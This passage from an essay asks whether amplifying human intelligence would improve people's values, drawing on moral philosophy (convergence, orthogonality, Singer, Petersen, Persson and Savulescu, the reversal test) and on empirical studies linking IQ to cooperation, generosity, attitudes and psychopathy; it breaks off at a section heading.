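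Facts about the world don't pick out the right process, because they don't settle how much weight a simple principle should have against a strong intuition. A person's present wishes about how to improve don't pick it out either, since they may conflict or be foolish, and he might choose a method that protects his prejudices from the start. His improved wishes can't settle it, because someone must first decide how to improve him. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, finds a similar difficulty for practical decisions, which is that idealising produces so many ideal selves that an ordinary person gets no determinate advice. Horne thinks subjectivists can solve it. Carlsmith concludes that a person can give her hypothetical selves as much authority as she likes, but must make that choice herself.

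She could try to avoid the choice by improving in small steps, with each version of her approving the next. When she is tired, she can trust her rested self, who can then decide what to read. This works well for obvious faults such as tiredness and haste. But a long series of small steps may change her in ways she would have refused to accept all at once, and she could approve every step whether she was learning or her values were drifting.

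### The same experiences in a different order

Learning gives people new wishes, as well as correcting their mistakes about how to get what they already want. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. The scientist could not have had that wish without his education. If the hunter-gatherer knew more, he would acquire new wishes too, and these might depend on what he learned first.

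Suppose Ruth will spend a year in a hospital where patients suffer pain that the doctors could relieve, and a year in a care home where well-meaning staff make every decision for the residents. If the hospital comes first, she decides that suffering is the worst thing there is. She then thinks the staff at the home have the right aim but should pay more attention to how the residents feel. If the home comes first, she decides that nobody may run another person's life. She then thinks the hospital's main fault is that patients can't choose their own treatment.

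A small model shows how this difference could last. Ruth's values lie on a scale from −10, where only freedom matters, to +10, where only the relief of suffering matters, and she starts at 0. The hospital moves her up 4 points and the home moves her down 4, but an experience has half its effect if she already leans the other way. Afterwards she thinks both experiences over repeatedly, in the order she had them, and each moves her by the same rule every time.

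| Stage | Hospital first | Home first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After the first experience | +4 | −4 |
| After the second experience | +2 | −2 |
| After thinking both over once | +4 | −4 |
| After twice | +6 | −6 |
| After three times or more | +8 | −8 |

Thinking them over in the opposite order would take Ruth to +10 or −10 instead, so the two outcomes would still not converge. She has had the same experiences and knows the same facts in both cases, and further reflection only makes the difference larger.

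The result depends on the rule that halves the effect of unwelcome experiences. Without it, Ruth would return to 0 in either case. A critic could call the rule confirmation bias and expect better thinking to cure it. That objection would be fair for beliefs about the age of a rock, because the bias keeps people from reaching a true answer. But to say that Ruth gives the home too little weight, the critic must already know how much weight it deserves, and on a subjectivist theory her reflection was supposed to determine that. Learning that the order had influenced her could make her less certain, but it would not show her which order was better.

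Real people may not follow any such rule. The model shows only that full information and repeated reflection do not guarantee a single outcome, even for one person. Yudkowsky would count the difference between the two Ruths as spread and leave the question open, but the actual Ruth, who had her experiences in only one order, might not see it as open.

Whole societies could diverge more. People's values come partly from their upbringing, religion and culture, and a small event can change a culture a great deal over time. Someone might be able to predict the range of a society's future values but not where in that range they would settle, much as climate is easier to predict than weather. Genetic engineering could widen the range by changing inherited temperament as well. Anyone able to change what others want could also leave them fully satisfied with values they would once have rejected.

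### Wide and partial convergence

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research group Forethought, considers how far people would agree if the future went reasonably well. In that future, people have survived, have extremely capable AI advisers and have not locked themselves into some bad arrangement. Convergence is wide if most people with power reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and are strongly motivated to pursue it. It is partial if only a minority do, perhaps as few as one in a million, weighted by their power. These people must want to do whatever is best, even if it surprises them. Someone devoted to fighting poverty does not qualify if they would carry on unchanged after learning that something else mattered more.

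MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that wide convergence will happen. People agree today about the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure diseases. With enough power, the first might fill the world with featureless bliss and the second with people who achieve difficult ambitions, and each might consider the other's world mostly a waste. Some present agreement also comes from outside pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop, and its president reported a revelation against the practice in 1890. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

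People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who have gone only ten metres from the same starting point. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and nearly three kilometres apart after 100 miles. But this assumes open ground, and if the land slopes down to a single valley, walking further will bring them together.

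If there is an objectively correct morality, people might converge on it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the correct view would seem strange to most people, who might avoid learning it or learn it and not act on it. If there is no correct morality, people would have to settle many details the same way to converge, with nothing to guide them. Even two people who want to maximise total happiness would have to agree on which experiences are happiest and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

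This pessimism depends on Forethought's assumption that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so that a small moral disagreement can lose most of it. People who would settle for a world without hunger, torture or tyranny need to agree on much less. Amplified researchers whose only task was making AI safe would need to agree on even less, unless they went on to run the world for centuries.

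MacAskill and Moorhouse also question the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. They think shared human preferences are too imprecise to lead everyone to one exact goal. A stronger influence, such as experiences whose goodness is evident to whoever has them, might lead everyone there, but it would probably affect other kinds of mind too. If they are right, what Yudkowsky and Soares call the "pre-aligned" nature of humans might keep amplified people broadly decent without leading them to the same goals on reflection.

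Partial convergence looks more promising because people who disagree can trade. Suppose Ada and Ben each own half of a northern region and half of a southern one. Ada values the whole north at 9 and the whole south at 1, while Ben values them the other way round. Each starts with land they value at 5. If Ada takes all of the north and Ben all of the south, each has land they value at 9. But if both value the north at 9 and want to use it in incompatible ways, no exchange of land can benefit both. Forethought gives the example of two people who care about worship but serve different gods. Each may gain more from a deal with an environmentalist than with the other worshipper, even though the two worshippers seem more alike.

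People with ordinary ideas of a good life might be content with our own galaxy and trade away all the others to a minority who want as many happy lives as possible. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, from less than 1 percent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 percent. These figures are personal judgements, and they allow for the possibility that trade fails. It might fail if only a few people held power, because it would be less likely that any of them had the right values. A small amplified elite would create this risk unless its members were chosen very well.

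Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless a person who does care hands over resources. If the person who cares refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he hands them over, he has less to spend on anything he thinks good. On views that give great weight to bad outcomes, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value that trade had created. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that people with such different values would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

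## Whether better reasoning changes what people want

Michael Smith hopes that fully rational people would agree, but that depends on whether reasoning can give people new basic desires, not just better ways of satisfying old ones. Followers of David Hume deny that it can. They think people should correct beliefs that don't fit the world, but should respond to unmet desires by trying to change the world. Followers of Immanuel Kant think some things are worth wanting and others are not, so knowledge should change desires, and rational people should eventually want the same things.

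*What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) presents the dispute in those terms. A reader commented underneath that this is unfair to both Hume and Kant. Hume knew that people often drop a desire once they learn that it rests on a mistake. Kant thought the moral law binds anyone who acts, whatever they want, and he gave the most credit to people who do right while still wanting to do wrong. If the reader is correct, clear thinking could make a Kantian behave better without changing her desires.

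Both sides can therefore accept that information changes which things people want as a means to something else, but they disagree about whether reasoning can change which things people want for their own sake.

### Values that rest on beliefs

Some people object to amplification on the ground that humanity needs better values, not more cleverness. Benson-Tilsen answers in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that "even values depend on understanding", and that reaching the understanding has often taken unusually insightful people. His remark suggests the following argument:

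1. People's values rest partly on their beliefs.
2. Some of these beliefs are false, and false beliefs usually make values worse.
3. More intelligent people would have fewer false beliefs.
4. People whose beliefs change will change the values that rest on them.
5. So more intelligent people would have better values.

Racial prejudice is a good test case. The philosopher Tom Douglas suggested that people could improve morally by weakening certain emotions, including a strong aversion to particular racial groups. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) doubts that this aversion is a brute reaction like a fear of spiders. He thinks it usually comes from false beliefs and reckless generalisation, which education and clearer reasoning can correct. He notes that racism has declined dramatically over the last hundred years without any drug or genetic treatment. However, he credits laws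 and public disapproval as well as education, and laws can stop people from discriminating without changing their minds.

Better understanding can also make a belief more motivating. Benson-Tilsen imagines trying to take a woman's blood with a needle after telling her that it has just been in a person with HIV. She recoils, although the virus is invisible, because she understands infection well enough to feel the danger. Perhaps a more intelligent official would feel the harm a regulation does to people he will never meet. But the woman already wanted to stay healthy, and her knowledge only connected that desire to the needle. An official who doesn't care about strangers could understand the regulation's effects perfectly and still feel nothing.

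The claim that false beliefs usually make values worse is also uncertain. A man may pay all his taxes because he wrongly believes that the authorities check every return. If he becomes clever enough to work out that they check only one in a hundred, he will be tempted to cheat. If years of paying have taught him to value honesty for its own sake, he will probably keep paying, but otherwise his better reasoning will make him worse.

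Intelligent people also don't always use their intelligence to correct themselves. Benson-Tilsen admits that very smart people can talk themselves into falsehoods, but he thinks this is harder when the danger is near and concrete. For example, people rarely jump off roofs because they believe they can fly. He expects understanding to reduce self-deception because it makes more dangers seem concrete. But understanding could also make people better at inventing excuses, and we cannot tell from his argument which effect is larger.

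Even if the argument is sound, values may improve more slowly than abilities. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen notes that changing people's values may depend less on new ideas than on patient persuasion and time. People need time to notice conflicts between what they claim to value and how they live, and to find a way to give up old positions. A scientist might see within a minute that she can't defend eating meat but go on eating it for ten years, during which she could invent a great deal.

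### From consistency to impartiality

Peter Singer, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), compared reasoning to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to each other.
2. "It benefits me" does not persuade anyone else, so they must give reasons that would hold whoever was speaking.
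3. A consistent person will see that many of these reasons apply to outsiders too.
4. Better reasoners notice such inconsistencies more often and find them harder to ignore.
5. So better reasoning leads people to care about a wider circle of others.

Suppose a villager argues that nobody may take his grain because his children would go hungry. His neighbours accept this, and then someone points out that children in the next valley go hungry when the village raids it. To be consistent, he can stop supporting the raids, find a relevant difference between the valleys, or care less about hungry children everywhere. Consistency alone does not determine which he chooses, and he might instead keep using impartial reasons in public and selfish ones in private.

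In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to argue from consistency to impartiality without relying on the need to justify oneself to others. He writes about AI, but he begins with a problem that people have too, which he calls Hume's dilemma. If someone changes a final goal for a reason, the reason seems to come from a deeper goal, which was her real final goal all along. If she has no reason, the change is arbitrary and she has learned nothing. Yet when Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, readers think his basic values have changed for the better.

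Petersen responds that most final goals are vague. Scrooge may always have wanted happiness, but that goal gave him little guidance. When he works out what happiness consists of, he is partly finding means to an old goal and partly forming a new one, with no sharp line between the two. He judges his answers by coherence, meaning how well all his beliefs and aims fit together, and treats none of them as beyond question. Coherence is substantial enough to guide him but too formal to count as another goal.

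Petersen argues that coherence also limits how a person can treat her future self, using a case that Derek Parfit invented and Sharon Street developed. Hortense cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that she never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for next Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her present aims conflict with those of her future self, and a coherent planner would avoid this by treating her future self's aims as her own.

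The next step is to extend the argument from future selves to other people. Henry Sidgwick stated the standard objection in the nineteenth century, that the distinction between one individual and another is real and fundamental. A woman who gives up a holiday to pay for her own old age gets something back later, but she gets nothing back if she does it for a stranger's old age. Petersen answers that software can copy and divide itself, so an intelligent program would find no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant, or between its own aims and those of its makers. By looking for coherence among everyone's aims, it would be doing something very close to ethics.

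This answer suits emulations much better than people with edited genes, who would still have one body each. Even an emulation with a thousand copies might extend its concern to all of them and no further. Petersen also accepts that the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering casts doubt on the idea that coherence alone makes anyone moral. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 percent, partly because his argument needs several plausible claims all to be true. Six independent claims that are each 82 percent likely have about a 30 percent chance of all being true.

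Steven Pinker looked for evidence of Singer's escalator in history. IQ scores rose by about three points a decade through much of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn, and some of the largest gains were on tests of abstract reasoning. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker proposed that there had also been a moral Flynn effect, in which learning to think abstractly made it easier for people to imagine being in someone else's position, and this helped to reduce violence. Flynn recalled asking his father's generation how they would feel if they woke up with black skin. They told him it was a stupid question, because that had never happened to anyone. People who refuse to consider hypothetical cases are hard to persuade with arguments that depend on them.

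The mechanism is believable, but the historical evidence for it is weak. The rise in IQ scores overlapped with two world wars, and by Pinker's own account, homicide in Europe had fallen steeply in the centuries before IQ tests existed. If the gains were in general intelligence, the average person in 1900 would have been about as intelligent as someone who scores 70 by recent standards, which Flynn found hard to believe. Many of the gains probably reflect familiarity with a particular style of thinking. That might still help morally, but schools can teach it without amplifying anyone. Benson-Tilsen suggests that human affairs also improved over the long run because richer societies are able to care more. The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb argue that the largest wars are too rare for seventy years without one to establish a trend.

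### Moral truths that clear thinkers might find

Another argument treats ethics as a subject in which people can make discoveries:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. Sufficiently clear thinkers would discover these truths.
3. Anyone who fully understands a moral truth is moved to act on it.
4. So sufficiently clear thinkers would act well.

Kant thought that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If rationality rises with intelligence, then very intelligent people should also be very good. But Kant's idea of rationality arguably includes morality, whereas amplification would raise the ability to solve problems. Someone could become much better at solving problems without becoming any more rational in Kant's sense.

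Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) that moral truths exist. They adopt Sidgwick's principle that, from an impartial point of view, one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's. Critics often object that evolution gave people whatever moral feelings helped their ancestors reproduce, so these feelings are a poor guide to truth. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept this for feelings such as love of kin and the desire for revenge. But evolution would hardly have favoured equal concern for strangers, so they think people probably reached that principle by reasoning, just as they discovered higher mathematics, which their ancestors did not need.

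The comparison with mathematics is less secure than it looks, because mathematicians usually settle disagreements about proofs, whereas philosophers have disagreed about Sidgwick's principle for 150 years. The principle could also have come from people feeling sympathy for those around them and then extending it more widely because they like tidy rules. Sidgwick himself never managed to show that a consistent egoist is irrational.

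A more familiar objection to the claim that understanding a moral truth moves people to act on it is that people often fail to do what they know they should, whether from weakness of will or because they are busy with other things. Harris distinguishes knowing what is good from "being better at being good". A defender of the claim can reply that people who fail to act don't fully understand the moral truth. But if full understanding includes acting well, greater intelligence is no longer enough to guarantee full understanding.

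Even if clear thinkers discovered the truth and followed it, other people might not like the result. The Oxford University Press essay imagines superintelligent beings who study the universe until they find a God or a cosmic purpose and abandon their earlier aims for it. They might conclude that humans don't matter and reluctantly set them aside. The essay allows that humans would be more likely than such beings to end up with values that suit humans. That is reassuring only if people's shared nature influences their conclusions, but a discovered truth should not depend on the nature of whoever discovers it.

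### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known contrary view is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) proposed in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

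The thesis fits well with Hume's view of motivation, but Bostrom argues that it could be true even if Hume was wrong. If some beliefs can move people to act without a desire, an intelligent mind might still have other desires strong enough to outweigh those beliefs, or might never acquire the beliefs. It might also be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He thinks Hortense could be extremely good at all three even if her indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational. Likewise, he thinks a mind could be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty people need to grasp moral truths.

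The forum post *the domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, they rule out a large share of the possible combinations of intelligence and goals. Bostrom's reply works only for minds that can't fully grasp those truths or that have stronger conflicting desires. A sand-counting machine with no moral understanding is easy to imagine, but a woman who already understands cruelty and promises would be much less likely to lose that understanding by becoming better at everything else. She could still want something else more.

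In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why an intelligent mind might keep a strange goal even when it can see the alternatives. They imagine an alien offering you a pill that would make you care above all about producing tiny titanium cubes. After taking it, you would beg not to change back, because then there would be fewer cubes, but that gives you no reason to take it now. A mind that already wanted only cubes would likewise see no reason to change, even if it knew it could learn to enjoy happiness or friendship.

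### From all possible minds to human ones

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It leaves open how often intelligence and good goals occur together in humans, which is a factual question. If 90 of the 100 most intelligent people in a country were kind and 10 were cruel, the thesis would be true of them, and so would the claim that intelligence usually comes with kindness. The thesis does imply that we can't rely on intelligence alone to produce good goals.

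Bostrom treats humans as a special case. He notes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains are almost identical and their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. He also thinks an emulation might inherit the motives of the person it was copied from and keep some of them after becoming superintelligent, though copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them.

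The titanium cube argument gives some reason for optimism about humans. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to argue that AIs without "some seed of care" for human values would not grow to care about them. Most people already have that seed. A kind woman who could redesign herself would refuse to become cruel, just as you would refuse the pill, because she would foresee hurting people she now wants to protect. Unfortunately, a man who enjoys dominating others would have a similar reason to refuse to become kind.

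But people don't usually guard their goals as carefully as the cube-maker does. Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their final values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. Some people also want to change, for example to become more compassionate. This gives reasoning more influence over humans than over a mind with one fixed and precise goal. A selfish man who half wishes he were generous can argue himself into generosity, though a generous man with a partly suppressed contempt for weakness could also argue himself out of generosity.

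Hume's view therefore allows that reflection can change people. People have many conflicting desires, and thinking can strengthen one at the expense of another without creating new ones. The desires amplified people end up with would then depend largely on which ones they start with and which of these they would be proud to keep.

### More power without more self-control

The three arguments for improvement would be less urgent if greater intelligence didn't make people more dangerous. Benson-Tilsen illustrates the worry that it could with a three-year-old who has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. The comparison is imperfect, because an amplified adult would at least start with adult self-control. But the restraint that is enough for an ordinary chemist might not be enough for one who can design weapons in an afternoon, and the usual methods would not aim to strengthen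 it.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a similar argument about society in 2008. They had in mind cognitive enhancement generally, including much smaller gains than Benson-Tilsen's. Harris quotes their five claims, which amount to this:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress.
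3. In a huge population, some people will want to cause such harm unless humanity improves morally on a large scale.
4. Nobody can yet bring about so large an improvement, or is likely to soon.
5. So faster science is in one respect a change for the worse, until someone finds effective ways to make people morally better.

If *N* people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a chance *p* of using them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The values below are invented for illustration.

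| People with the means | Chance of a catastrophe if *p* is 1 in 10 million | Chance if *p* is 1 in 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 5% |
| 10 million | 63% | 39% |
| 100 million | over 99.9% | 99% |

Making everyone half as likely to misuse the means nearly halves the danger when few people have them, but makes hardly any difference when many do. This supports Persson and Savulescu's view that a modest moral improvement would not be enough. It also shows how much could be gained by keeping *N* small or by improving defences so that attempts fail.

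Harris thinks cognitive enhancement is the best hope for such defences. He also rejects the first of the five claims, arguing that someone who raises the alarm in a burning school can save many lives in a minute, and that in 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa helped to stop a bomber on an aircraft carrying 290 people. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that these opportunities are rare. Almost any driver could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but most drivers will never have a chance to save that many. They add that a life depends on many conditions, so removing one can be enough to end it, but preserving it requires keeping nearly all of them in place.

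Persson and Savulescu seem to be right that it is easier to do harm than good, but Benson-Tilsen draws the opposite conclusion from this. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, whereas a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Since good outcomes require more ideas than bad ones, he expects extra intelligence to help people achieve good outcomes more than bad ones. Which view is right for a particular technology depends on how far it has developed. Cleverer people may add more to the defence than to the attack if people already know how to cause a disaster, but they will bring the disaster closer if it still requires a difficult discovery.

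The two sides disagree less about what to do than their tone suggests. Persson and Savulescu deny that they want to halt cognitive enhancement, and ask why humanity can't pursue both cognitive and moral enhancement. They later argued that technological progress became harmful overall about half a century before they wrote, when it first gave people the means to destroy all worthwhile life, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. They still want more science, because finding biological ways to improve people's motives requires it. Fenton's *The perils of failing to enhance* had already made that point against their original paper. Gordon and Ragonese's *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* similarly argues that putting moral enhancement first would threaten its development.

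The remaining disagreement is about whether better reasoning is enough. Harris thinks moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, and he worries that treatments aimed at emotions would weaken good ones as well as bad ones. A person who felt no strong aversion to a torturer would not be morally better. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) they add that effective moral enhancement presupposes moral reasoning. Harris's own distinction between knowing what is good and doing it supports them, because if people often know what they should do and still don't do it, improving their knowledge won't solve that problem. But his worry about side effects is also fair, since nobody has a treatment that increases compassion for victims without, say, making people too lenient towards those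 who harm them.

### The reversal test

Someone who doubts that greater intelligence would be good can be asked whether less would be better. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed this idea in 2006 as the reversal test. Benson-Tilsen applies it to the risk that AI will kill everyone:

1. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk.
2. It is not very plausible that today's level of intelligence happens to be the best one.
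3. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

He admits this is not really a proof. People who oppose a change often just prefer what they are used to, and the test requires them to give a reason. The test also applies to values. Few people think that lowering everyone's IQ by 30 points would make people kinder, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if kindness peaked at exactly today's average intelligence.

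Nuclear weapons already exist, and lowering everybody's intelligence would make people less able to manage them. This is a reason not to reject the first step on the basis of Persson and Savulescu's argument, even though a less intelligent species might never have built the weapons.

The best reply is that today's level of intelligence might be special because society has adapted to it. Parents, teachers, courts and regulators have learned to deal with people in roughly the present range of ability. Benson-Tilsen makes this case himself in his list of possible harms. People far outside the range would be harder to teach, befriend, correct or catch in a lie, so society might fail to pass its values on to them. A sudden fall in intelligence would also be damaging, because many people could no longer do the jobs that others rely on. If so, change in either direction is bad, and it is no coincidence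 that today's level is better than the alternatives.

The reply works better against rapid change than against gradual change, because institutions can adapt again if they have time. IQ scores rose by about 30 points over the twentieth century, and schools and courts kept working, although this is weak evidence if much of the rise was not in general intelligence.

Bostrom and Ord devised a further test to separate the costs of change from a preference for the present. In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a permanent genetic treatment would raise intelligence just enough to cancel it out. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone will gradually become more intelligent than before. Someone who thinks today's level is best should want to stop this, perhaps by damaging people's brains slightly.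 If that seems absurd, the objection was probably to the speed of the change or the risks of a particular method rather than to higher intelligence.

Neither test supports a very large increase. If halving a patient's dose of a medicine would help her less, and her current dose is unlikely to be exactly right, then a slightly larger dose may well help, but ten times the dose could kill her. Similarly, the reversal test gives some reason to expect that people with a few extra IQ points would be no worse than people today, but hardly any reason to expect the same of people seven standard deviations above the mean.

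## How very intelligent people behave and what they value

Nobody has made people much more intelligent and observed what happens to their motives. But people already differ in intelligence by far more than embryo selection could add, so researchers can check whether more intelligent people behave better or hold better values.

### Cooperation among equals

*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016; published in a journal in 2019) reports an experiment in which British students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. In each round, two players chose separately whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got 48 points, and if both defected, each got 25. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other got 12. After each round, the pair had a 75 percent chance of playing together again. Otherwise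 both moved on to new partners. The researchers had tested everyone's abstract reasoning beforehand and, without explaining why, put high scorers and low scorers in separate sessions.

Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. Over the session, the high scorers' rate rose to between 80 and 90 percent, while the low scorers stayed at about 40 percent. The difference doesn't seem to come from kindness, since the high scorers were no more likely to say they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50 percent, cooperation stayed flat or fell in all but one of the high-scoring sessions.

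The number of rounds affects how always defecting compares with cooperating until the partner defects. Pairs play an average of four rounds when the chance of continuing is 75 percent, and two when it is 50 percent.

| | Four rounds on average | Two rounds on average |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cooperating with a partner who reciprocates | 192 − 125 = 67 | 96 − 75 = 21 |
| Loss from cooperating with a partner who always defects | 100 − 87 = 13 | 50 − 37 = 13 |
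| Share of partners who must reciprocate for cooperation to pay | 16% | 38% |

The high scorers cooperated when it was clearly to their advantage and mostly didn't when it was riskier. The low scorers' main mistake was defecting more often just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points and usually lost them many more. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism, raised cooperation by about 10 percentage points at the start, but its effect faded as people learned from experience.

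Later experiments support this interpretation. A follow-up by the same team found that intelligence does not predict whether people cooperate in the first round but does predict fewer errors in carrying out a strategy, and *Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2025) replicated this. In *Rationality and Cooperation*, Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026) separated intelligence from consistency. They measured consistency by asking 256 people to make 25 choices about risky allocations of points and checking whether the choices fitted together. The most consistent quarter ended up cooperating almost 80 percent of the time, against about 50 percent for everyone else. Consistency was only mildly correlated with intelligence, so raising IQ might not make people much more consistent.

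There is some evidence that more intelligent people act fairly even when they have no strategic reason to. Proto and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment with a trust game, in which one player could send money to another, who could return some of it. People played only once, so they had no future reward to protect. More intelligent players sent more. When they were the ones returning money, they gave back more to generous partners and less to stingy ones.

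The experiments are least reassuring about how intelligent people treat those who are less intelligent. In *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) found that players with lower intelligence scores earned more in mixed groups than among themselves, while higher scorers earned less. Those players did not know each other's scores. When Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues revealed the scores in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, cooperation fell because the more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. In a different game, where two players had to coordinate but preferred slightly different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force the one they preferred. Amplified people would usually know they were cleverer than the person they were dealing with.

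### Giving to strangers

Experimenters often measure generosity with the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger who has no say. In this and similar games, some researchers find that intelligent people give more, some find that they give less, and a few find no difference.

In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2025) matched the military test scores of 1.2 million Swedes, nearly all men, to official records of what they did decades later, rather than studying behavior in a laboratory. According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), men who scored one standard deviation higher were 40 percent more likely to give to charity and 31 percent more likely to vote. These are relative increases, so if 10 percent of average scorers gave, 14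 percent of the higher scorers would.

Intelligent men might give more because they come from families that encourage giving. To check, Elinder and Erixson compared the twins within 5,890 pairs. In a 2023 draft, this reduced the increase per standard deviation of intelligence from 41 to 26 percent for giving and from 30 to 11 percent for voting. So family background probably explains a good part of the link, but not all of it. The comparison doesn't fully control for genetic differences, because the records didn't distinguish identical twins from fraternal ones, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people.

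The Swedish study counted a gift of 200 kronor, about 20 dollars, as giving, and the vote it measured was for the European Parliament. Its result is evidence of ordinary public spirit, not of how someone would use great power. By contrast, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) asked 662 people how much they had donated and how long they had volunteered, and found almost no correlation with IQ (0.01 and −0.06). Their sample was far smaller and they relied on people's own reports, so the Swedish result deserves more weight, at least for Sweden.

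### Attitudes and values

*Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) reports on 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970. Those who scored higher on intelligence tests at age ten were more likely at thirty to oppose racism, support working women, hold socially liberal views and trust democratic politics. The association was strong. Education accounted for part of it, but the social class of people's jobs did not. Because the tests came first, the attitudes at thirty can't have caused the scores.

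Tobias Edwards and colleagues reached a similar result in 2024 by comparing siblings in more than 300 American families. The sibling with the higher IQ tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian, and so did the sibling with more of the genetic variants associated with cognitive performance. This is the closest existing evidence on what embryo selection might do, because embryo selection is a choice between potential siblings.

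It is harder to say whether these attitudes show better values. Someone who thinks racism is wrong will count its decline as an improvement. But intelligent people may also be quicker to learn which opinions their educated peers respect, and in Britain in 2000 those opinions were liberal. In a society whose educated class admired something terrible, the same skill could give them worse values. The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert tested the intelligence of 21 leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg. They averaged about 128, and Hermann Göring scored 138. People of low intelligence rarely reach high office, so the scores don't show that intelligence made anyone a Nazi, but they do show that it doesn't reliably stop a person from becoming one.

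According to GOOD's *Smarter people tend to care less about moral values*, Zakharin and Bates at the University of Edinburgh found in 2025 that people with higher cognitive ability endorsed moral foundations less strongly. Moral foundations are broad concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty and purity, that psychologists use to describe moral outlooks. One explanation is that analytical people examine their moral intuitions instead of just accepting them. Someone who does that might agree less strongly on a questionnaire but treat people just as well, or might be starting to explain the intuitions away. The study did not measure conduct, and the direction of causation is uncertain.

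### Exploitative personalities

Psychologists have measured how intelligence correlates with psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness), narcissism (an inflated sense of importance and entitlement) and Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation of others). In 2013, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues pooled dozens of samples and found no meaningful relation between general intelligence and any of the three traits. In 2019, Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues combined 143 studies of antisocial traits and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, so more intelligent people were very slightly less psychopathic on average.

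With that correlation, someone with an IQ of 145, three standard deviations above the mean, would on average be 3 × 0.07 = 0.21 standard deviations less psychopathic than an average person. If psychopathy scores follow a bell curve and people become dangerous at two standard deviations above the average, about 1 in 44 people of average intelligence would be dangerous, compared with about 1 in 75 people with an IQ of 145.

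Even this small difference may be partly an illusion. Many studies use questionnaires, on which clever manipulators can more easily hide their contempt for others, and studies of prisoners leave out people clever enough to avoid conviction. Still, the evidence doesn't support the fear that intelligence itself makes people callous.

### Reasoning in one's own favour

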